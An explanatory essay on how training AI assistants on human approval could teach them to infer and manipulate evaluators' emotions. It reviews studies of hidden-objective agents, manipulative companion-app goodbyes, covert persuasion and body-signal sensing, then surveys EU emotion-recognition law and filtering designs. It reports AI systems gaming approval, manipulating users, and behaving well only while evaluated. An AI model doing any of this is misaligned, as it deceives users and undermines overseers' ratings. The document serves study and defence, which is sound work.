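Comforting a distressed caller raises the rating in the same way as the joke, by improving the caller's mood, so the incentive is the same. Unlike the joke, comfort is part of what the caller needed, and hardly anyone would object to learning that the assistant had tried to provide it. The rating becomes misleading if the comfort also distracts the caller from an unsolved billing problem. A reward based only on the rating cannot distinguish helpful comfort from comfort that distracts, so training would reinforce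 both.

### What disclosure does to influence

Experiments with real disclosures both support and complicate the idea behind this test. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their support by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure and by 13.1 when a label told them it was an AI, which nearly everyone already knew. When they also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

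The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so even arguments that people can inspect lose force when the speaker turns out to have an agenda. A drop in effectiveness therefore doesn't prove manipulation. Harmless tact can lose its effect too, since a compliment tends to work less well once its purpose is explained. It is better to ask whether the person would accept the behaviour, knowing its purpose, than whether it would still work.

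Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested disclosure during the conversation. 488 people sought advice from an agent that was secretly steering them towards a harmful view. For some, the interface labelled the agent's tactics and hidden aims as they appeared. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the agent's view than those of people without the labels.

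The labels came from the agent's own plan, which it had to write before each reply. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text of the replies. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11.

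Manipulative conversations can be hard to remove from training data because a transcript may not show why the assistant delayed some news or told a joke. The assistant's explanation may not help either, since the models that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback usually justified their harmful replies as good for the user.

### Agents with hidden objectives

People can be easily influenced without noticing. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did not exist or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with an AI agent.

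One agent tried to benefit the user. A second had a hidden objective to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
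| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the one with a hidden objective.)

The helpfulness ratings matter most for training on approval. With emotional problems, the agent with the hidden objective more than tripled the rate of harmful switches, but people rated it almost exactly as helpful as the neutral agent. A reward based on their approval would barely have distinguished the two agents, though it would have done somewhat better with purchases.

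The tactics added no clear harm, and they made people more suspicious. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% when the agent had only the objective. Most of the tactics were pleasant. In the emotional scenarios, the agent tried to induce pleasure in 45.8% of its replies and used guilt trips in 5.1%.

The study measures how susceptible people are to manipulation. Sabour and colleagues told the agents to manipulate people, so the results do not show that training on approval would lead a model to manipulate. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

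### Companion apps and goodbyes

Commercial products already use this kind of emotional pressure. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to a user's goodbye from each of six companion apps, after short conversations in which GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

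The audit cannot show where the behaviour came from. The apps may have learned it from training on engagement, or their makers or the people who wrote the characters may have added it on purpose. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can work without it.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

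| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objecting that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained part of the extra writing after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, as they might with a person. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

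Training a system to maximise messages or minutes would reward the hint. Complaints might not reveal the problem, because although people rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, it did not make them more likely to want to quit. Training a system on ratings would probably discourage at least the clingy replies. None of these tactics required inferring emotion, since the only cue was "goodbye" or something similar.

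### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Kirk and colleagues suggest that single-conversation experiments may underestimate how much influence an AI gains through a sustained relationship. The longest test so far, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found very little influence. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

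Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved them by 21. Part of the difference may come from exposure, since the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and the open one was limited to that subject.

Even strong persuasive effects tend to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation. When the team contacted the same people again in September 2026, 1.9 points remained. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results of such studies have not carried over to the real world.

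These findings are more reassuring about elections than about evaluations. Evaluators usually give their rating within seconds or minutes of the conversation, before an effect has time to fade. Much like participants in a persuasion study, they are already engaged in the conversation and expected to give a judgement at the end. Their mood is also probably easier to change than a political opinion.

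Evidence changes beliefs more than rhetoric does, at least in one well-studied case. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories much less than the standard version did. A version that supplied relevant facts but was not told to persuade reduced it by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Being informative would therefore be an assistant's best way to win lasting agreement, but training on immediate ratings does not require it.

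### Tailoring to the person

An assistant can use an evaluator's feelings to tailor its message, so studies of personalised persuasion give some idea of how much more persuasive this could make it, but there are few of them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly personalised a model's messages.

Later results are mixed. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that messages customised to the recipient were hardly more persuasive than a single generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

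Emotion inference is often wrong, so the consequences of wrong personalisation matter. An assistant that soothes a calm evaluator may lose approval, as in the worked example of honest and soothing replies. It could avoid this risk by using the same emotional appeal with everyone. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) notes that people may respond to appeals to emotion or authority even if the speaker has no accurate idea of what they are thinking.

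Those studies of personalisation mostly used fairly stable facts about a person, whereas *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used live body signals. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model also received figures on how their heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, and instructions to infer their state and adapt to it without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

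While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 in conversations with the signals and 2.33 in those without. Over the whole study, they moved towards the chatbot's opinion in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. The first result is especially relevant because people were rating an assistant that was monitoring their bodies.

The instruction to adapt, rather than the signals, may have made the model more convincing, because the model received that instruction only when it also received the signals. Its style did change, and question marks appeared in 68% of its replies per conversation instead of 92%. A better comparison would keep the instruction and give the model another person's heart rate.

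A preliminary test suggests that the model adapted consistently to emotion only when it had both the signals and an instruction to use them. Judges saw adaptation in almost every reply when it had both, in 15% of replies when it had only the instruction, and in 3% when it had only the signals. Similarly, in Mangla's telephone scenarios, the leading voice systems acted on a caller's emotion only if they had a rule about it. Training on approval might have the same effect as such a rule, but nobody has tested this with body signals.

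After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. Disclosure always came before the third conversation, so tiredness or practice could also explain the fall. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell how. A general notice about sensing may therefore not give an evaluator enough information to correct a score.

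### The case for assistants that notice feelings

Many researchers have good reasons for wanting machines to respond to emotion. Kirk and colleagues connect the early aims of affective computing, the study of emotion in computing, with the work of the computer scientist Rosalind Picard. At first, researchers mostly tried to make machines process and predict people's emotional signals. Later work paid more attention to how feelings develop as people and machines interact.

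The clearest benefit of inferring emotion is detecting distress. Wei and colleagues cite systems that adapt coaching to stress or fatigue, and others that offer help when a wearable detects stress. Ignoring feelings can do harm. In the phone calls that Bartelds and colleagues simulated, an agent that acted on the customer's fear could have questioned the bank transfer and perhaps prevented a fraud.

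Emotion inference could also make assistants more accessible. Some people find it very hard to put their feelings into words, and a tired or ill person may lack the energy to explain that an answer is too long. An assistant that noticed could shorten it without being asked. But the inferences may be less accurate for people whose faces or voices express emotion differently from those in the training data, and these people may be among those who need the feature most.

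A tutor that detects frustration could offer an easier exercise before the student gives up, but it should sometimes let the frustration continue, since people often learn through difficult work. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a conflict between a person's present and future selves, and they suggest that some assistants should accept short-term discomfort for long-term growth. A tutor rewarded for a student's smiles would tend to make the exercises too easy. Rewarding it for the student's results a month later would give it a reason to choose the right difficulty.

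Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness and may help prevent suicide, but warn that easy relationships with an AI could leave people less able to handle disagreement with other people. A lonely user might give top ratings both to a companion chatbot that helps them call a friend and to one that makes calling a friend seem unnecessary.

To provide these benefits, an assistant must observe how someone feels while it helps them, but its developer doesn't need to use that person's immediate approval as the reward. The developer could instead judge a distress detector by whether callers got the right help, and a tutor by what its students learned.

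## How emotion-recognition law applies to raters and users

The European Union bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or bodies, with narrow exceptions, but lets companies do this to customers under certain conditions. Paid raters therefore have stronger legal protection than consumers, although assistants are most likely to observe evaluators' feelings during live calls with consumers.

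These rules are in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. One company can be both. The European Commission has published non-binding guidelines on several parts of the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

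### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. "Purpose" means the use the provider intends, as described in the system's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A system that can detect anger may therefore fall outside the definition.

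The Act's examples of emotions include anger, amusement and satisfaction. The European Commission interprets the term broadly in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), so a company can't escape the rules by calling anger an "attitude". Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Software that detected only fatigue in raters would therefore fall outside the definition, even if tired raters gave lower scores.

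Biometric data includes facial expressions, voice, eye movements, heartbeat and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. The definition therefore covers an assistant that infers annoyance from how the user types, but not one that infers it from the words "this is the third time I've asked". A cascade, which works from a transcript, also seems to fall outside the definition.

Detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, isn't emotion recognition under the Act. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. Concluding from the smiles that a newsreader is happy would be emotion recognition. A developer that rewarded a model for users' smiles would have a weak case for saying that its software only counts them, because the count is useful as a reward only if smiles indicate satisfaction, which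 is one of the emotions the Act lists.

A model that predicts scores directly from faces without estimating any emotion, as in the museum study, is harder to classify. A regulator could treat the prediction as an inference about the evaluator's satisfaction, or about the intention to press a particular key. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines explain what an intention is, and that the ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't mention intentions, although the Commission interprets the ban as covering them.

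### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, and selling systems for that purpose. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists it after the amendments of 2026. Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers justified the ban by citing the power employers and schools have over people, and doubts about whether such systems work.

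The Commission interprets "workplace" to include any physical or virtual space where people do tasks assigned by an employer or by an organisation they are affiliated to, whether they are employees, contractors, trainees or volunteers. This covers contractors who rate answers from home. The ban also protects job applicants, so a company that selects raters with a screening test, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could not use emotion recognition in the test.

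Whether an emotion-recognition system is legal depends partly on whose emotions it infers. In the Commission's examples, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but it may use it to track customers' anger. The Commission also considers it illegal to monitor the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even when the aim is to prevent conflict.

The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety uses, but the Commission interprets them narrowly. Medical use means therapeutic use of certified medical devices, or help for people with conditions such as autism. Safety means protecting life and health. General monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify, so a company could not rely on these exceptions to monitor how raters cope with disturbing material. Even where an exception applies, the employer may not use the data for any other purpose, which would rule out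 using it to compute a reward.

The Commission also permits emotion recognition for training staff, for example to speak more calmly, if the results don't reach the people responsible for personnel decisions and don't affect the working relationship. This example doesn't cover training a model on a rater's emotions, though a developer might argue that doing so is equally harmless to the rater.

People who rate answers through an online platform may have further protection under an EU directive on platform work, which the European Commission says applies from December 2026. Article 7 prohibits digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. The prohibition isn't limited to biometric data, so it could also cover emotions inferred from a rater's typed messages. EU countries have to put the directive into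 effect through national laws, and whether it protects a particular rater will depend on how the platform organises the work.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) applies to all AI systems, including text chatbots, and protects people outside work as well. It prohibits a system from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

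Under the European Commission's guidelines, manipulation does not require intent. The guidelines explain that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is close to the fourth premise of the risk argument. The guidelines also give an example of deception during testing, in which a system recognises that it is being evaluated and suppresses undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends.

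The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what might happen to an evaluator, such as being cheered up just before giving a score. Harm to other people also counts, so a regulator could in theory consider harm to later users if inflated scores lead a company to release a dangerous model. The regulator would have to show a plausible causal link from the technique to the scores and from the scores to the harm, which would be difficult because thousands of ratings and many other factors influence a release.

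The ban is more likely to apply when a user acts on harmful advice. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water. This would break the law if some users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, even if the provider never intended that harm. The simulated chatbot that praised a pharmacist's plan to steal medication might meet the same conditions if it gave that praise to a real user.

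In the guidelines' examples, a company manipulates consumers if it secretly infers their emotions so that it can offer a more expensive product when they are most likely to buy. Openly analysing customers' emotions to give them better support is lawful persuasion. A companion chatbot may also use emotion technology to make itself more engaging, provided that it isn't likely to cause serious harm such as unhealthy dependency.

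Providers can also defend themselves by taking precautions. The Commission doesn't consider a technique purposefully manipulative if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. This gives developers a legal reason to test whether training on approval has made an assistant manipulative.

### High-risk systems

Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban is "high-risk". Providers may sell such a system but must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give several examples that resemble ways of evaluating an assistant:

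- **Game testing:** a system that measures players' excitement, anger or frustration from their faces, posture and gaze, so that the developer can improve the game.
- **Call-centre customers:** a system that estimates callers' satisfaction from tone, pitch and volume, even if the company only wants statistics.
- **Smartwatches:** a watch that infers its wearer's mood from signals such as heart rate and voice, even if nobody else receives the result.

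The game-testing example is the closest to training an assistant on people's reactions, since in both cases a company uses those reactions to improve a product. The call-centre example shows that a system can be high-risk even if it never changes how the company treats the caller.

Under the draft, AI companions based on language aren't automatically high-risk, but they may be if the provider intends them to infer emotions from a user's voice or face during calls. The Commission assesses components that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system, so a provider could not avoid the classification by having one program label the user's emotion and another write the reply.

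The public consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines were apparently not final on 20 July, since the transparency guidelines the Commission issued that day refer to them without a document number but include one for the guidelines on banned practices. The May examples are therefore best treated as provisional.

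The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and other uses in the same list, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. This was partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

### The duty to inform

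Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the AI Act has required deployers to tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them. Until the high-risk requirements apply, this is the Act's main rule specific to emotion recognition outside work and education.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people must receive clear information no later than their first exposure to the system. One example is a pop-up that tells players, before a computer game starts, that the system records their faces and captures their emotions. The duty covers later analysis as well as live use, so a company that analysed emotions in stored calls would have to inform the callers.

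Article 50(3) doesn't require the company to explain why it uses the system, although data-protection law does require it to disclose its purposes. A company could comply with the article by announcing that its assistant detects emotions, without saying that the results affect replies or training. Evaluators might then know about the sensing but not how it affects them, as in the virtual-reality experiment with body signals.

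It can also be unclear who has to give the notice. The duty falls on the deployer, but a person who uses AI for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer. If a consumer uses a mood-tracking assistant only for their own benefit, there may be no deployer to inform them. If the company that provides the assistant also uses the inferred emotions, for instance to compute a reward, it is probably a deployer.

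### Five evaluators under the Act

The table applies to a system that is on the market and whose provider intends it to infer emotions from any voice or video it receives.

| Evaluator | Workplace ban | High-risk rules from December 2027 | Duty to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater on a live call | Applies | Irrelevant, since the use is illegal | Doesn't make the use legal |
| Paid rater reading transcripts | Doesn't apply | Don't apply | Doesn't apply |
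| Consumer on a voice call | Doesn't apply | Apply | Applies if the company is a deployer |
| Volunteer product tester | Depends on the arrangement | Apply if the ban doesn't | Applies if the ban doesn't |
| User of a text-only chat | Doesn't apply | Don't apply | Doesn't apply |

**The paid rater on a live call** has the strongest protection. The article has no exception for consent, so the company can't make the practice legal by asking raters to agree to it. But many raters work outside the EU. The Act covers foreign companies if the output of their AI system is used in the EU. When a US company infers the emotions of raters in Kenya, it uses those inferences outside the EU, even if it later sells the resulting assistant in Europe. It is doubtful that the ban covers this.

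A paid rater who reads transcripts gives the assistant no biometric data, but the rating software could still collect some. If the software tracked raters' eyes to predict which answer they would prefer, as in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the company would have to consider whether it was inferring emotions or intentions in the workplace.

The workplace ban does not protect a consumer on a voice call. But an employer that provides the same assistant to its staff, or a school that requires students to use it, may not use it to infer their emotions. Providers often can't know where people use a general-purpose system. The European Commission suggests that providers exclude banned uses in their terms and act when they learn of violations.

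Volunteer product testers are the least certain case. The Commission includes volunteers in its definition of the workplace, but only when they do tasks for an organisation they are affiliated to. Someone who follows a company's test plan every week fits that description better than someone who downloads an early version for their own errands. The draft's game-testing example doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't specify whether the players are staff, volunteers or customers.

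The rules on emotion recognition do not protect users of text-only chats, even if the developer trains the assistant on emotions inferred from their messages. Only the ban on harmful manipulation and more general laws would apply, although most of the evidence that training on approval causes harm comes from text.

### When emotion inference is only a side effect

Most assistants aren't sold as emotion recognition systems. A provider may describe its assistant as a tool for answering questions, even though it can also detect that a caller is crying. The most important open question for multimodal assistants is probably whether the rules on emotion recognition apply to such an assistant.

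The word "purpose" in the definition suggests that they don't. According to the European Commission's draft, a system isn't high-risk if its intended purpose doesn't include any of the listed uses. In a similar example from the guidelines on banned practices, a stadium's cameras look for aggressive behaviour in the crowd and also infer the emotions of security staff. The workplace ban doesn't apply, because assessing employees isn't the system's main aim, but the deployer has to make sure that employees aren't harmed as a result.

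Other passages suggest a stricter interpretation. The European Commission tells deployers not to use a general-purpose system that can infer emotions at work, unless a medical or safety exception applies. A footnote suggests that when a provider puts a system on the market, the ability to infer emotions may be enough for the ban to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a secondary function, such as emotion inference in meeting-transcription software.

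A provider's advertising could determine whether emotion-recognition law covers its assistant, since advertising helps to define the intended purpose. A company that promotes its voice assistant as sensitive to users' moods would find it hard to argue that emotion inference is accidental. This gives companies an incentive to say less about what their assistants can detect, even if those abilities stay the same.

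Defining emotion recognition by a system's purpose works badly for learned behaviour. If training on live approval taught an assistant to hide mistakes from people who sound frustrated, this behaviour would not appear in any manual or advertisement. The ban on manipulation fits better because it also covers implicit objectives that the provider did not intend, but it requires significant harm. An assistant that infers its evaluators' emotions without being designed to, and gains only slightly better scores, may therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

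### Research and testing before release

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a system before its release. The European Commission says developers may therefore experiment with functions that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. A separate exclusion covers systems that companies or universities develop and use only for scientific research.

Much of an assistant's training happens before release, so the exclusion could remove protection that raters would otherwise have. A developer could argue that a paid rater's live call with an unreleased model is part of development, so the workplace ban doesn't apply. The argument is plausible if the call takes place in a controlled setting and the only AI system involved is the one under development. It is weaker if the developer also runs a finished emotion classifier on the rater's face to compute the reward,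 because that classifier is already in use at a workplace.

The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The Commission gives the example of a town that tests facial recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival. A volunteer who uses an unreleased assistant for ordinary errands may be in a similar position. The exclusion also stops covering a version of an assistant once that version is released, so a company can't rely on it to train on customers' live calls. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to an unreleased successor of a product already on the market.

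Experiments that the Act excludes must still comply with data-protection law, which may be the more important protection for raters who talk to unreleased models.

### Data protection and the Budapest Bank case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data whether or not a company uses AI. In 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several GDPR rules by using AI to analyse the emotions in customers' and employees' voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It also held that the bank had to weigh employees' interests separately because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable.

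The decision went further than the AI Act's later ban because it also protected the customers. The authority treated the voice analysis as ordinary personal data, so the decision did not depend on the special rules for biometric data. A company that complies with the AI Act can therefore still break the GDPR.

The two laws also define biometric data differently. Under the GDPR, the data must allow or confirm the identification of a particular person, but the AI Act's definition omits this condition. The Commission applies the AI Act's broader definition to the workplace ban. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If a court agreed, the ban might not cover systems that infer a rater's emotions but cannot identify the rater.

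Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, one of the strictest state laws on biometric data in the United States, requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. The law regulates collection, not inference, so it applies to emotion recognition only if the software makes such a print or scan. An employer may make the release a condition of employment, so a rater in Illinois could have to accept a face scan to get the job. The EU's ban would protect a rater in France from emotion inference even if the rater had agreed to it.

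### Laws that require detecting distress

Some laws on companion chatbots require providers to detect certain emotional states. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer those users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar protocol. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year on their crisis referrals, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

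Both laws concern what users express, so an operator can probably comply by analysing their words. A transcript of a voice call would show an explicit statement about suicide but might leave out despair that is audible only in the user's tone. An operator that wanted to protect such users would have a reason to analyse their voices, but in the EU this could make its product a high-risk emotion recognition system.

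In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a broader duty in draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft would require providers to be able to recognise users' states, to assess their emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. It would therefore require some emotion inference in the kind of product where the European Commission treats such inference as a reason for stricter regulation.

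The Chinese draft also separated this duty from training. It prohibited providers from training models on people's conversations or sensitive personal information without their separate consent, unless another law allowed it. The American duties are also compatible with this separation, because an operator can refer someone to a crisis line without using their distress, or their gratitude for the help, as a training signal.

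## Designs that keep the evaluator's feelings from the model

Developers can reduce the risk by filtering the model's input or changing the feedback used to train it. An input filter removes emotional cues before they reach the model, which makes the evaluator's feelings harder to infer but doesn't stop the model from steering them. Changing the feedback weakens the connection between those feelings and the reward, and some changes also reduce how much reward the model can gain by steering them.

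### Sending only a transcript

The simplest filter is a cascade, which gives the language model only a transcript. This removes pitch, loudness and voice quality, as long as the transcription program doesn't add notes such as "sighs".

How much emotion remains in a transcript depends on how people talk. *Audio System One Model* (2026) reports that one audio language model kept 84% of its emotion-recognition score on podcast speech when it had only the transcript. On 17 other collections, most of them recordings of actors reading fixed sentences, the model did no better than chance from the transcript alone. Evaluators choose their own words, so the podcasts are the closer comparison. But the model scored only 0.311 out of 1 on the podcasts even with the sound, so its score had little room to fall. A transcript would hide more emotion from a model that made better use of the voice.

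An assistant that receives only a transcript misses whatever the speaker conveyed only by tone, so it may take a sarcastic "great" as praise. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) examined remarks whose words suggest the wrong emotion. Adding the sound corrected almost a quarter of the resulting errors in a collection of group conversations, but only about 3% in another collection.

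Transcription errors can also be a weak cue to how the evaluator spoke. In Tam and Chen's recordings, the software got more words wrong in whispered speech than in happy speech.

### Re-speaking the voice in a neutral tone

A speech-native model needs audio, but the audio doesn't have to be in the evaluator's own voice. A developer can transcribe the speech and have a text-to-speech program read it aloud in a standard voice. This hides as much as a transcript does if the program doesn't copy the speaker's timing or intonation. Voice conversion alters the original recording and usually preserves more of that timing and intonation.

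*Emotionless* (2019) tested an early form of voice conversion designed for voice assistants. Converting emotional speech to a neutral tone cut the accuracy of emotion recognition by 96%, but speech-recognition software then got 35% of the words wrong on average. Speech synthesis has improved greatly since 2019, so the word error rate should now be much lower.

Much simpler edits can also confuse a classifier. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (2025) found that changing the pitch and tempo of recordings with ordinary phone apps consistently defeated the emotion-inference models tested. The study left stronger classifiers fine-tuned for emotion recognition to later work. Those classifiers might still infer emotion from edited speech, because raising every voice by the same amount preserves the differences between voices, and a classifier trained on edited recordings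 could learn to use those differences. An assistant trained on edited speech could do the same.

Existing voice anonymisers are poorly suited to hiding an evaluator's feelings, since their developers often want to preserve emotion. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 36 systems had to hide the speaker's identity while preserving their words and emotional state. A system that succeeded at this would still pass an evaluator's annoyance on to the model.

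Some speaker anonymisers remove emotion unintentionally. Gaznepoglu and Peters (2025), in *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?*, studied one that converts speech into an intermediate description and then rebuilds the sound. They concluded that it lost emotion mainly because the description contained too little emotional information, which is what a developer would want from a filter. They also found that flaws in the rebuilt sound made emotion classifiers more likely to label speech "angry". Low classifier accuracy can therefore result from these flaws, even if some emotion survives.

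*Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (2024) found that emotion recognition software and speaker recognition software rely on overlapping features of the voice. This overlap makes it hard to hide a speaker's emotions while preserving their identity, or the reverse. A rating study can usually hide both without losing anything it needs.

### Faces and body signals

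Most evaluations don't need to show the assistant the evaluator's face. If a task needs video, for instance because the user is showing the assistant a broken appliance, the developer can use the rear camera or black out any faces.

Replacing the evaluator's face with a synthetic one doesn't necessarily hide their feelings. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Egin, Tangherloni and Dantcheva, 2026) describes a system that hides a person's identity but deliberately keeps their expression and pose. For *Chehre* (2026), researchers transferred the facial movements in 2,400 videos to synthetic faces. Points on the face moved similarly in the original and new videos, with an average similarity of 0.958, where 1 means the same pattern of movement. To hide emotion, the developer would have to give the synthetic face a fixed neutral expression.

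Covering the whole face still leaves posture, gestures and head movements visible. Hans the horse relied on a slight jerk of the questioner's head, and a black rectangle that followed the head would have shown the same movement. Covering the face also hides glances that people use to communicate. It would make the assistant much less useful to people who use sign languages, in which facial expressions are part of the grammar.

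Withholding body signals is easier, because the developer can leave the wristband unconnected, and few assistants would work any worse without it. The main remaining risk is video of bare skin, which can reveal the evaluator's pulse. Sending the model only one frame a second hides the pulse, though a microphone may still pick up fast breathing.

### Erasing affect inside the model

Concept erasure removes information after the model has received the voice. An audio encoder turns clips into vectors, or lists of numbers. If the vectors for frustrated and calm clips have different averages, a classifier can use the difference to tell the clips apart. An eraser changes the vectors to remove that difference while preserving as much else as possible.

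The best-known linear method, *LEACE* (2023), fits the eraser on labelled clips and can then apply it to new clips without labels. For two groups, it works as follows:

1. Rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and their components are uncorrelated.
2. Find the direction that runs from the average calm vector to the average frustrated one.
3. Move every vector to the overall average along that direction, leaving its position in all other directions unchanged.
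4. Undo the rescaling.

In symbols, a vector x becomes

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the average vector, Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the components vary together, and P picks out the direction found in step 2. Afterwards, the two groups have the same average. A linear classifier, which bases its answer on a weighted sum of the components, can then do no better on the fitting data than one that ignores the vectors.

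Groups with equal averages can still differ greatly. Suppose calm people speak at medium volume, while half of the frustrated people shout and the other half mutter. Both groups have the same average volume, but a rule that checks for unusually loud or quiet speech can tell them apart. A language model can learn such rules, so protecting against linear classifiers alone isn't enough to keep the evaluator's feelings from it.

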